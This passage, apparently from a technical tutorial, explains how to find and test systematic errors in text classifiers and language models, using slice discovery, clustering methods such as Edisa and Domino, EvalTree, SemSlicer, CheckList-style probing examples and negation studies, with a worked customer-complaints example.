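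The sample must be random because people usually remember the embarrassing errors. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate of how common each pattern is. If 11 of the 50 errors contain a negation, the true share among this model's errors could plausibly be from 13 to 35 percent. A pattern behind only 4 of the 200 errors has a 31 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

Categories are also more useful when they describe the input ("the message contains a negation") than when they guess at what the model did ("the model ignored the word 'not'"). A reader can check a description of the input and can apply it to messages that the model classified correctly, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

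Suppose the company goes through all its messages and finds a negation in 45 of the 200 errors, or 22.5 percent. If 22.5 percent of all messages contained a negation, a model with no special difficulty with negation would produce the same figure. But only 150 of the 2,000 messages, or 7.5 percent, contain one. The classifier gets 45 of those 150 wrong, or 30 percent, compared with 155 of the other 1,850, or 8.4 percent.

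### Slicing by known attributes

When each message comes with attributes such as its length, language or product category, a program can calculate the error rate for every value and combination of values. Slice Finder, which Yeounoh Chung and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early tool for this. The number of groups, or slices, grows quickly as more attributes are combined. Twenty attributes with five possible values each give 100 slices based on one attribute, 4,750 based on two and 142,500 based on three.

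Sorting these by error rate alone would put tiny slices at the top, since a slice with one message and one error has an error rate of 100 percent. SliceLine, a 2021 method by Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm, therefore trades error against size:

score = α × (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / n_S − 1)

Here e_S is the slice's error rate and e is the overall error rate, while n_S is the number of inputs in the slice and n is the total number. The user chooses α, which can be at most 1. The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole dataset scores 0.

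With α at 0.95, the negation slice scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 12.3, or about 1.3. A slice of 10 messages with 3 errors has the same error rate but scores about −8. If the company lowered α below about 0.86, the negation slice would also score below 0. The choice of α depends on how much small groups matter, which the company can't determine from the data. For example, 10 messages that report an injury may deserve more attention than 150 with a negation.

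The bigger limitation is that somebody must have recorded the attribute. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, note that early slice-finding methods often depended on such metadata, which may not include the property that matters. In practice, people slice by whatever is easy to obtain. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, found 17 slicing criteria in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. Nearly all came from existing labels or simple programs that measured things like text length.

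The explanations that researchers propose after reading a model's errors are often hard to program. Yang and colleagues cite eight explanations for the errors of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and consider half of them hard to program. One of the hard ones is that the models struggle with pairs that require real-world knowledge.

Even negation is hard to find with a keyword search. A search for "not", "never" and words ending in "n't" misses "I have yet to receive my parcel" and wrongly matches "not only cheap but fast". On a set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that searching for "location" retrieved only 5.9 percent of the reviews about location. A longer pattern retrieved 65 percent, but they wrote it after reading nearly a third of the reviews it was supposed to find.

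### How much an error rate can establish

The error rate in a slice is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the slice's size. The *Wilson interval* is a standard confidence interval for a proportion that works reasonably well even for small samples. For 45 errors in 150 messages, the 95 percent interval runs from 23 to 38 percent, so even the lower end is far above the 8.4 percent error rate elsewhere. For 3 errors in 10 messages, it runs from 11 to 60 percent. A slice of 10 messages with the classifier's ordinary error rate of 10 percent would have three or more errors by chance about 7 percent of the time.

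Searching through many slices makes chance findings much more likely. If someone tests 200 harmless slices at the 5 percent level, about 10 will look like error slices. The worst of them will also look worse than it is. Suppose each of the 200 slices has 50 messages and a true error rate of 10 percent, and the slices don't overlap. The chance that at least one contains 11 or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 22 percent, is then 85 percent. On new messages, that slice's error rate would probably be about 10 percent.

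One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 slices, each would have to be significant at the 0.025 percent level instead of the 5 percent level. The negation slice easily meets that threshold, because it differs from the other messages by more than eight standard errors, but a small slice with a real problem could miss it. The number of tests should also include slices that someone looked at informally and dropped, which people tend to forget to count.

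The alternative is to search for slices in one half of the data and test the few best candidates on the other half. This is much better when an algorithm used the model's errors to form the slices. Some messages are then in a slice partly because the model got them wrong, so the error rate measured on those messages is too high.

A slice can be real and still not be worth much effort. The number of extra errors is the slice's size multiplied by the difference in error rates, here 150 × (0.30 − 0.084), or about 32. If the company reduced the error rate on negated messages to the 8.4 percent seen elsewhere, accuracy would rise from 90 to 91.6 percent, and about 168 of the 200 errors would still need an explanation.

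### Clustering: Edisa

*Slice discovery* looks for error slices automatically, without a list of properties fixed in advance. Most methods represent each input by its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content, and then look for clusters with many errors. For the complaints classifier, one cluster might contain messages from satisfied customers who write "no problems at all", and another might contain messages from angry customers who write "this is not what I ordered". The classifier could wrongly label the first group as complaints and the second as not complaints.

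Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, present a method of this kind for text classifiers, called Edisa. It uses three pieces of information about each message in a labelled validation set:

- Z, the embedding of the message, after a step that compresses it to 128 numbers
- Q, the probabilities that the classifier assigned to the labels
- E, the *error distance*, which is the correct answer minus Q.

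If a message is not a complaint, the correct probabilities are 0 for "complaint" and 1 for "other". A classifier that instead predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an error distance E of (−0.9, 0.9). For a confident correct answer, both numbers are close to 0. E therefore shows whether the classifier was wrong, in which direction and by how much.

Edisa then assumes that the messages come from a fixed number of hidden slices, 128 in the main experiments. Each slice j has a probability P(j) and its own bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions for Z, E and Q. The likelihood of message d together with slice j is

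L(d, j) = P(j) × P(Z | j)^γ × P(E | j)^λ × P(Q | j)^μ

The exponents γ, λ and μ control how much each kind of information counts. Hua and colleagues set γ to 0.15, so an embedding that is 1,000 times more likely under one slice than another favours that slice by a factor of only 2.8. With an exponent of 1, the factor would be 1,000.

The program estimates the distributions with a standard procedure called *expectation-maximisation*. It starts with rough guesses, calculates how strongly each message belongs to each slice, re-estimates the distributions from those memberships, and repeats the last two steps to increase the total likelihood. It then assigns each message to the slice with the highest L(d, j). A slice counts as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on its members is below a chosen threshold δ.

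Edisa can also use the fitted slices to flag new, unlabelled messages. E is unknown for these, so Edisa sums the likelihood over E's possible values and flags any message that falls in an error slice. Hua and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.1 to describe known errors, but swapped the two values to flag new messages, because a method that relies heavily on the correct answers during fitting does badly when they are unavailable.

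One of their datasets was CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Of the two groups they give of ungrammatical sentences that the model accepted, one has misused prepositions, as in "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on" and "It is Kim whom Sandy relies". The other has faulty superlatives, such as "the most kind answer" and "a kindest answer". To find such descriptions automatically, they wrote or trained detectors for 38 features, including negation, sentence length and mentions of a religion, and tested which features were unusually common in each error slice.

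Hua and colleagues tested the flagging on nine datasets with three classifiers. They compared Edisa with Domino, an earlier slice-discovery method, and with picking the examples on which the classifier was least confident. The table shows the average share of flagged examples that the classifier misclassified.

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
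| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Edisa did best on average, but it sometimes found only a few more errors than picking the model's least confident predictions. With BERT on CoLA, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 test sentences, and BERT had misclassified 24 of them. Of the 38 sentences on which BERT was least confident, it had misclassified 21. Judging by the random sample, BERT probably misclassified about 230 sentences in all, so Edisa found roughly a tenth of its errors.

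Edisa is also sensitive to its settings. When Hua and colleagues raised γ to 1 on CoLA, it flagged only one sentence, which the model had classified correctly. They recommend a validation set at least twice the size of the test set, which many companies won't have.

Edisa's main advantage over a list of uncertain examples is that it puts errors into groups that someone might be able to describe. Its results were less impressive in a direct test using planted errors that shared a known feature. Its error slices recovered 59 percent of the planted cases on average, against 54 percent for Domino, but precision was only about 19 percent for both. Edisa also assigns each example to only one slice, so a message that is both negated and sarcastic has to go in one group or the other. It works only for classifiers built on encoder models such as BERT, not for models that generate text.

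### Domino and the test with planted slices

Domino uses nearly the same mixture as Edisa, but it treats the correct label and the prediction as separate categories with one shared weight, whereas Edisa uses continuous error distances and probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the continuous version easier to tune.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed *DOMINO* mainly for images. It uses embeddings that place images and text in the same space, so it can also propose a description of each slice. To do this, it averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result.

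The Domino paper also introduced a large test for slice discovery, with 1,235 cases in which a model was deliberately made to do badly on a known slice of inputs. Domino identified the slice in only 36 percent of cases, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The planted slices were of three types, each corresponding to a different fault in the training data: some were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the model had learned (such as skies without birds for a bird classifier), and others had many wrong labels. The negation slice could be any of these. There may be too few negated messages in training, "thank you" may usually mark a non-complaint, or annotators may have misread double negatives. The company would need a different fix for each cause, but the error rate looks the same in all three cases.

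Later methods do better on this test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links every example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and calls a slice coherent if many links connect its members. Its algorithm looks for a slice of limited size that maximises the classifier's total loss plus a weighted count of these links. Among the ten strongest members of each slice it found, 47 to 61 percent belonged to the planted slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36 to 53 percent for Domino. The new method needs only a loss for each example, so it isn't restricted to classification.

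### Finding slices for language models

Language models complicate all this because they don't choose from a short list of labels, and one benchmark can test hundreds of skills. One response is to group the questions by the skill they require. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, build a tree of skills in four stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's content.
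2. A second model turns each description into an embedding.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every question is on its own. At each split, it picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation.
4. A language model works back up the tree and summarises the skills under each node.

The tree has broad skills near the top and narrower ones further down. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1 percent at calculating combinations and arrangements but only 49.1 percent at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A single score for the whole benchmark would not show this difference.

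The user sets an accuracy threshold τ to decide which nodes count as weaknesses. At each node, the program computes the probability of getting the observed number of correct answers or fewer if the model's true accuracy were τ. If τ is 60 percent and the model answers 18 of 40 questions correctly, that probability is 3.9 percent, so the node counts as a weakness at the 5 percent level. With 9 correct answers out of 20, the accuracy is the same but the probability is 13 percent, so the node does not count as a weakness.

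EvalTree reports a node only if the node and all its large enough children pass the test for weakness. Otherwise, it searches further down the tree. For example, if a model is weak at algebra overall but does well at basic arithmetic operations, "algebra" is too broad a description, and the real weakness may be abstract algebra.

Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests and leave any adjustment to the choice of τ, so the false-alarm rate for reported nodes is unknown. But accuracy on the weak nodes was also generally below τ on questions held out from the search. They also tested EvalTree on simulated results with weaknesses they had chosen, and it recovered these better than two earlier methods for most list lengths. They then used the weaknesses EvalTree found to choose new training data to repair the model.

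A model can also score poorly on a node because of a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a node about sensitive communication where small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. The node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Whether GPT-4's low ranking there counts as a failure depends on whether one thinks it should have refused.

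Sometimes a developer wants to know where a new model differs from an old one. Tjuatja and Neubig built BehaviorBox to compare two language models word by word on ordinary text. For each word, it takes an embedding of 768 numbers from a separate model and appends the probability that each of the two models gave to the word. The two probabilities would have almost no influence beside the 768 numbers of the embedding, so they scaled the probabilities up to 70 percent of the total magnitude. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors. It has 3,000 latents, about 50 of which are active for each word.

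Each latent in the autoencoder picks out a group of words in similar contexts. BehaviorBox keeps a group if one model's probabilities for those words are typically much higher than the other's, and a language model writes a label for the group, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. The autoencoder's embeddings come from a third model, so the method shows where the two models' predictions differ but not what happens inside either model.

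These comparisons found differences that averages had hidden. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, against 9.9 for the base version, yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 groups. Comparing Llama 2 with OLMo 2, another open model family, produced the largest number of distinct groups, even though the two had almost the same perplexity at each size. To check whether such differences also appear when the models write freely, Tjuatja and Neubig compared how often Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B produced eight strings. The frequencies of six strings differed significantly in the predicted direction. All eight were surface features such as tabs, commas and quotation marks, so the test provides little evidence about errors of reasoning.

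*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes an automated version of hand coding called ErrorMap. A language model writes down the problem behind each failure, groups the problems into categories over several rounds, and then assigns every failure to a category. Applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of error types for comparing models across fields. ErrorMap can process far more failures than a person could read. But like hand coding, it examines only failures, and its categories describe what went wrong. If a fifth of a model's failures are calculation errors, the model may calculate badly, or the benchmark may be full of calculations.

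Another approach still involves a person but requires less work from them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start from an error that someone has noticed. For example, when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 wrongly answered Montreal, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. It also gave a wrong answer when asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. The method would propose a similar question like this one and ask a person whether the answer shows the same mistake.

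In their experiments, the slices were predefined groups of online comments, and a classifier learned to recognise members of a slice from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The most efficient strategies were those in which the annotator labelled the comments the classifier was least certain about. For a slice called "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8 percent accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

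The 85.8 percent accuracy is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of comments belong to the slice. If half did, the result would be impressive, but if only 14.2 percent did, a program that always answered "no" would score the same. Other versions of the method scored between 81 and 83 percent with 1,000 to 3,500 labels, and the simpler classifier improved little on this slice below 1,000 labels. These results would fit a slice containing roughly a fifth of the comments and a classifier that had learned little more than to answer "no", though they don't prove it. Precision and recall for the slice would show whether the classifier had learned more than that.

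### What people conclude from a slice

A discovered slice is only a list of inputs. Before anyone can act on it, a person or a model has to describe what the inputs have in common, and that description may be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people describe slices correctly. It used photographs instead of text, but clustering methods for text work on similar principles.

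They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday scenes and chose five of the objects, including giraffes and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from another method called PlaneSpot, and four random sets of the model's errors, which made 60 slices in total. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw the top 20 pictures from 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the students described a group on which they thought the model did badly and marked the pictures that fitted the description.

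The researchers then searched the test data for pictures that matched each of the 180 descriptions. They found at least 15 matching pictures for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures matching the description, out of 20 |
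|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino and PlaneSpot both led to significantly more matching pictures than random errors did, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. Even so, more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from Domino were wrong, and someone who relied on PlaneSpot would have been wrong about half the time.

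More surprisingly, Johnson and colleagues found that descriptions that fit nearly every picture in a slice were no more trustworthy than those that fit half of them. The correlation between the number of matching pictures and the size of the accuracy gap was only 0.08. Where at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60 percent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions based on the two methods. The three participants who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw, with all three giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

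Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms are designed to return errors. Suppose 100 customer messages mention refunds and the complaints classifier gets 10 of them wrong, which is its usual error rate. An algorithm that searches for similar messages with many errors might return a slice of 12 of the 100, including 9 of the 10 errors. Everyone who reads the slice will notice the refunds, and the description "mentions refunds" will fit all 12 messages. The error rate in the slice is 75 percent, but only because the algorithm left out 87 refund messages that the classifier got right, which readers of the slice can't see.

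This is a problem for work that treats coherence as the main measure of success, as Yu and colleagues do. A more compact slice is easier to describe, but even a good description will mislead if the sample is misleading. EvalTree is less exposed to the problem because it builds its tree from the questions alone, so each node contains questions the model answered correctly as well as those it got wrong.

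The study was small, testing one image model and two algorithms, and the percentages might differ for text. But the argument about selection doesn't depend on images, so it seems sensible to treat every discovered slice as a hypothesis until someone has checked it.

### Collecting every input that fits

Checking the description means finding all the inputs it fits and measuring the error rate on them. SemSlicer, Yang and colleagues' tool, uses language models to find the inputs. The user enters a description such as "negation". SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, has a strong model answer it for eight examples, and then gives the question and examples to a smaller, cheaper model, which answers the question for every input in the dataset. For the refund messages, it should return close to all 100, and the apparent error rate would fall from 75 percent to about 10 percent.

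Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members were known from human labels or from the way the datasets had been built. The model under test did significantly worse than average on seven of them. Using SemSlicer's versions of the slices, they found all seven, plus one false positive. Because they tested 26 slices at the 5 percent significance level, about one of the original seven could be a chance finding.

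SemSlicer did this even though its slices were far from perfect. Its best fully automatic version had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.6 percent. A moderately inaccurate slice can still be useful because wrongly included inputs usually dilute a high error rate without hiding it. If a fifth of the messages in the company's negation slice contained no negation and had the ordinary 8.4 percent error rate, the slice would show about 26 percent errors instead of 30. Inaccuracy would be more serious if the slicing model and the classifier made mistakes on the same messages. A complicated double negative might then be missing from the slice because it is hard to classify, and the measured error rate would be too low.

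Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were arguably errors in the human labels. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice but the human annotators had not, and thought that 24 did belong, such as comments about scripture or church in a slice on Christianity. For each slice, SemSlicer processed 6,000 comments in about 13 minutes at a cost of $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

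The description may need several attempts. One researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and received many that only contained words like "she". The researcher realised only after seeing this slice that they wanted texts about unequal power between men and women. The company might also find that "negation" covers both "no problems at all" and "this never worked", and that the classifier fails on only one of them. Each new version of the description is another test, so the company should test the final version on messages it didn't use to choose it.

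Even if the error rate stays as high on new messages, the property in the description may not be what makes them difficult. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, criticise methods that get their descriptions from an outside language model, because those descriptions have no direct connection to how the failing model reached its answer. They instead use models that first predict a set of named concepts and then base the answer on them, so one can change a concept and see whether the answer changes. This gives a more direct explanation, but most language models and classifiers aren't built this way.

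For an ordinary classifier, the company can at least compare its slice with other known attributes of the messages. For example, negated messages may tend to be long, and the classifier may have trouble with long messages. Suppose the errors divide as follows.

| | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Long messages | 36 of 90 (40%) | 62 of 410 (15%) |
| Short messages | 9 of 60 (15%) | 93 of 1,440 (6%) |

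Negated messages fail more than twice as often as others among both short and long messages, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. If they failed at the same rates as other messages of their length, there would be 17 or 18 errors among the 150 instead of 45. Length therefore accounts for about 5 of the 32 extra errors. But negated messages may also be more sarcastic, or more often about missing parcels, and the company can't tabulate a property it hasn't thought of. To separate the effect of negation from the effects of properties that tend to accompany it, someone has to write messages that differ only in the negation.

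## Testing an explanation with examples written for the purpose

The negation slice shows where the complaints classifier fails but not why, because negated messages may also differ from the others in unrecorded ways. A *probing example* is an input written or altered to test one explanation of a failure. The classifier correctly files "My parcel has arrived" under "other". If it gives the same answer for "My parcel has not arrived", the topic, tone and length can hardly be the cause, because they are almost the same in both messages.

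### Kinds of probing example

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a practice from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is a capability, such as vocabulary, negation or tolerance of typing errors, and the columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. A sentiment model should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
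- An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave its sentiment the same.
- A *directional test* changes something that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The last two types compare a model's answers with each other, so they also work on unlabelled text. To produce many examples, the tester writes a template with slots for, say, a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and a program fills the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists.

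Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows each system's failure rate on four of the minimum functionality tests, with one example from each test.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
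| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "That is a private aircraft." (neutral) | 0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |

BERT scored 91.5 percent on the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, and RoBERTa scored 93.9 percent. Testing on those sentences alone would therefore not have revealed BERT's trouble with negations at the end of a sentence.

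The last two rows show that such a test is easy to misread. BERT and RoBERTa almost always fail on "This aircraft is not private", but they do nearly as badly without the "not". They were trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, so they rarely gave a neutral answer. Negation does seem to matter for the commercial services, because they handle the version without "not" well.

CheckList also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2, so most of the gain came from the list.

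In debugging, a *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ only in the property under test, like the two parcel messages, so the test includes the comparison with the plain version. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat".

A *contrast set* extends this to several small edits of one test item, most of which change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give the example of a true sentence about two similar dogs facing each other in a photograph. Changing the dogs to cats, or two dogs to three, makes the sentence false. A model passes only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly, which they call *contrast consistency*. This strictness is useful because a classifier that always answered "complaint" would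 get half the messages in the parcel pairs right but would not pass a single pair.

Researchers who knew the datasets well wrote contrast sets for ten of them, usually spending one to three minutes on each example. On DROP, which tests arithmetic and comparison over a paragraph, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on only 39 percent of the sets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 84.2 percent. People scored 94.3 percent on the original reviews and 93.9 percent on the edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model has not learned the right distinction, but passing can't prove that it has, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

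A *counterfactual edit* changes a suspected cue in an existing input to test whether the model relies on that cue. Suppose a model correctly labels the sentences "The shop closes on Sundays" and "The shop never closes" as a contradiction. Rewriting the second sentence as "The shop is open all week" removes the word "never" but keeps the contradiction. If the model's probability for "contradiction" drops sharply, it was probably relying on "never".

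Testing with examples written for the purpose matters because a cue can predict the label in the training data without the model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern, and a third checks that the correct label has not changed.

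Ten patterns in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern made its label's odds ten times higher in the data, but neither model relied on it. On sentiment data, BERT relied on none of the 13 testable patterns. This is less surprising given that an edit that removes "wonderful" from a positive review has to keep the review positive, probably by using another word of praise.

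Finally, one can write a whole test set that includes cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models trained on MNLI assume that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other. MNLI had 2,158 training examples that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. The paper's test set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the shortcut fails. HANS covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 examples for each. The shortcut being tested gives the right answer for half of them.

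BERT and three other models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. This gap is much stronger evidence that the models used a shortcut than a modest fall in overall accuracy would be.

### Does the classifier ignore negation?

The company now writes two sets of 100 pairs of messages, based on those its customers send. In the first set, the messages in each pair differ only in a negation, which should change the answer. In the second, they differ only in length, which should not change the answer. For example, one message might begin with "I am writing about the order I placed last week", while the other leaves this out. The classifier fails to change its answer in 40 of the negation pairs and wrongly changes it in 5 of the length pairs.

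The 95 percent intervals run from 31 to 50 percent for the first rate and from 2 to 11 percent for the second. The classifier clearly misclassifies many negations even when the rest of the message stays the same, while extra words alone rarely cause an error. This is strong evidence that negated messages do not fail merely because they are longer. However, the classifier does not ignore negation entirely, since it would then have failed all 100 negation pairs.

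The 40 and the 5 are also not directly comparable, because the first counts answers that wrongly stayed the same and the second counts answers that wrongly changed. A classifier that tended to keep its answer after any small edit would do badly on the first set and well on the second, even if it had no special difficulty with negation.

To test this, the company needs a third set of pairs, such as "The parcel arrived intact" and "The parcel arrived broken", in which a small edit that doesn't involve negation should change the answer. If the classifier changes its answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, the problem is specific to negation. If it does so in only 60, it responds too weakly to small edits in general.

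Counting changed answers can also make the classifier look better than it is. It might label "My parcel has arrived" as "complaint" and "My parcel has not arrived" as "other". Both labels are wrong, but the pair would be among the 60 apparent successes because the answer changed. Contrast consistency would count it as a failure.

Length could still matter in combination with negation. Among the company's real messages, the classifier got 15 percent of the short negated ones wrong and 40 percent of the long negated ones. Pairs that change one property at a time can't explain that difference. The company would have to write each message in four versions, short and long, with and without the negation, and check whether the classifier misses more negations in the long versions. Even then, the test would only cover messages made longer by an added opening sentence, while a real customer's message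 may be long because it covers three separate problems.

The 40 percent also isn't an estimate of the error rate on real negated messages. When the answer doesn't change, the model has mislabelled exactly one of the two messages, possibly the one without the negation. Real messages also contain other clues, such as "this is unacceptable" after a statement that a parcel has not arrived.

The pairs also don't show whether the weakness comes from too few negated messages in training, wrong labels, or a *spurious correlation*, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it.

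### What similar tests find in newer models

Much larger models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added "not", "never" and similar expressions to questions from six benchmarks. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. For example, a model that had named Madrid as the capital of Spain then had to name something that is *not* its capital, such as any other city. Eight models repeated their original answers in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 48 percent of its answers on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 60 percent. The changed answers were nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

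Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They also tended to give the same answer to different negated questions. If a model usually answers "Paris", it will do well when the negated question is about Spain and badly when it is about France. A repeated answer can therefore have at least two contributing causes.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model gives the same answer with and without "not", the word has usually still affected its scores. One reported failure is "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The researchers gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation. For each pair, they compared each model's scores for two endings, one right for the plain sentence and one right for the negated sentence. The right ending scored higher for 92 to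 97 percent of the plain sentences but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Yet in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, the negation shifted the scores towards the ending that was right for the negated sentence.

Suppose a model assigns "bird" 20 times the probability of "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", and twice the probability after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The negation has reduced the ratio tenfold, but "bird" is still the more probable answer.

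The company should therefore look at the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels, because two different faults can leave the label at "other". If adding "not" raises the probability of "complaint" from 0.05 to 0.45, the classifier responds to the negation, but not strongly enough. If the probability stays at 0.05, the classifier may not respond to the negation at all.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran invariance and directional tests on a much larger scale. They changed texts for four tasks in 36 ways and gave the original and changed texts to an older version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. In 18 percent of 561,267 tests, the answers didn't have the expected relation to each other. This happened in 27 percent of the tests that added a negation.

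A model can also pass these tests by making the same mistake twice. In about 27 percent of Cho and colleagues' tests, the two answers were related as expected even though the first was wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that models which applied concepts more consistently were *more* vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark performance. Invariance tests are useful for finding errors, but passing one is poor evidence that an answer is right.

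### Searching for failures automatically: ProbeLLM

All these tests require someone to suspect a weakness first. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) instead searches for weaknesses by writing new questions. It starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong and builds trees of questions, each derived from an earlier one.

At each step, the program chooses between two kinds of search. In broad search, it groups the questions it has tried so far by topic, takes a typical question from each group, and has a language model write a new question on a different topic. In local search, it makes small changes to a single question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the failure recurs.

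The program makes this choice, and the choice of which question to build on, with a score:

score = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has already explored that branch, N is the same count for the branch above it, and β sets how much weight little-explored branches get. Suppose N is 50 and β is 0.5. A branch with 12 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82. A branch with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, so the program explores the second branch next, although its failure rate is lower. As the program collects more attempts there, the second term shrinks and the failure rate matters more.

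ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers. The language model that writes them can run Python code and search the web to work out the reference answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's response agrees with that answer.

To group the failures, ProbeLLM first has a language model describe what went wrong in each one. It then embeds each question together with its description, so that failures with similar mistakes end up close to each other. A clustering program finds the dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. For each group, a language model describes the pattern using a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help show where the weakness stops, which people can't see when a slice contains little but errors.

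One of the resulting groups concerned database design. The model stored each author's name in the books table even though it had created a separate authors table, which defeats the purpose of separating the two.

Huang and colleagues ran the search for 100 steps on each benchmark. Across four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75 percent of the questions on average, and its failures formed 16 groups. GPT-5.2 failed 29 percent, and its failures formed 5 groups, one of which concerned a narrow topic in spectroscopy. The program looks for questions the models will get wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

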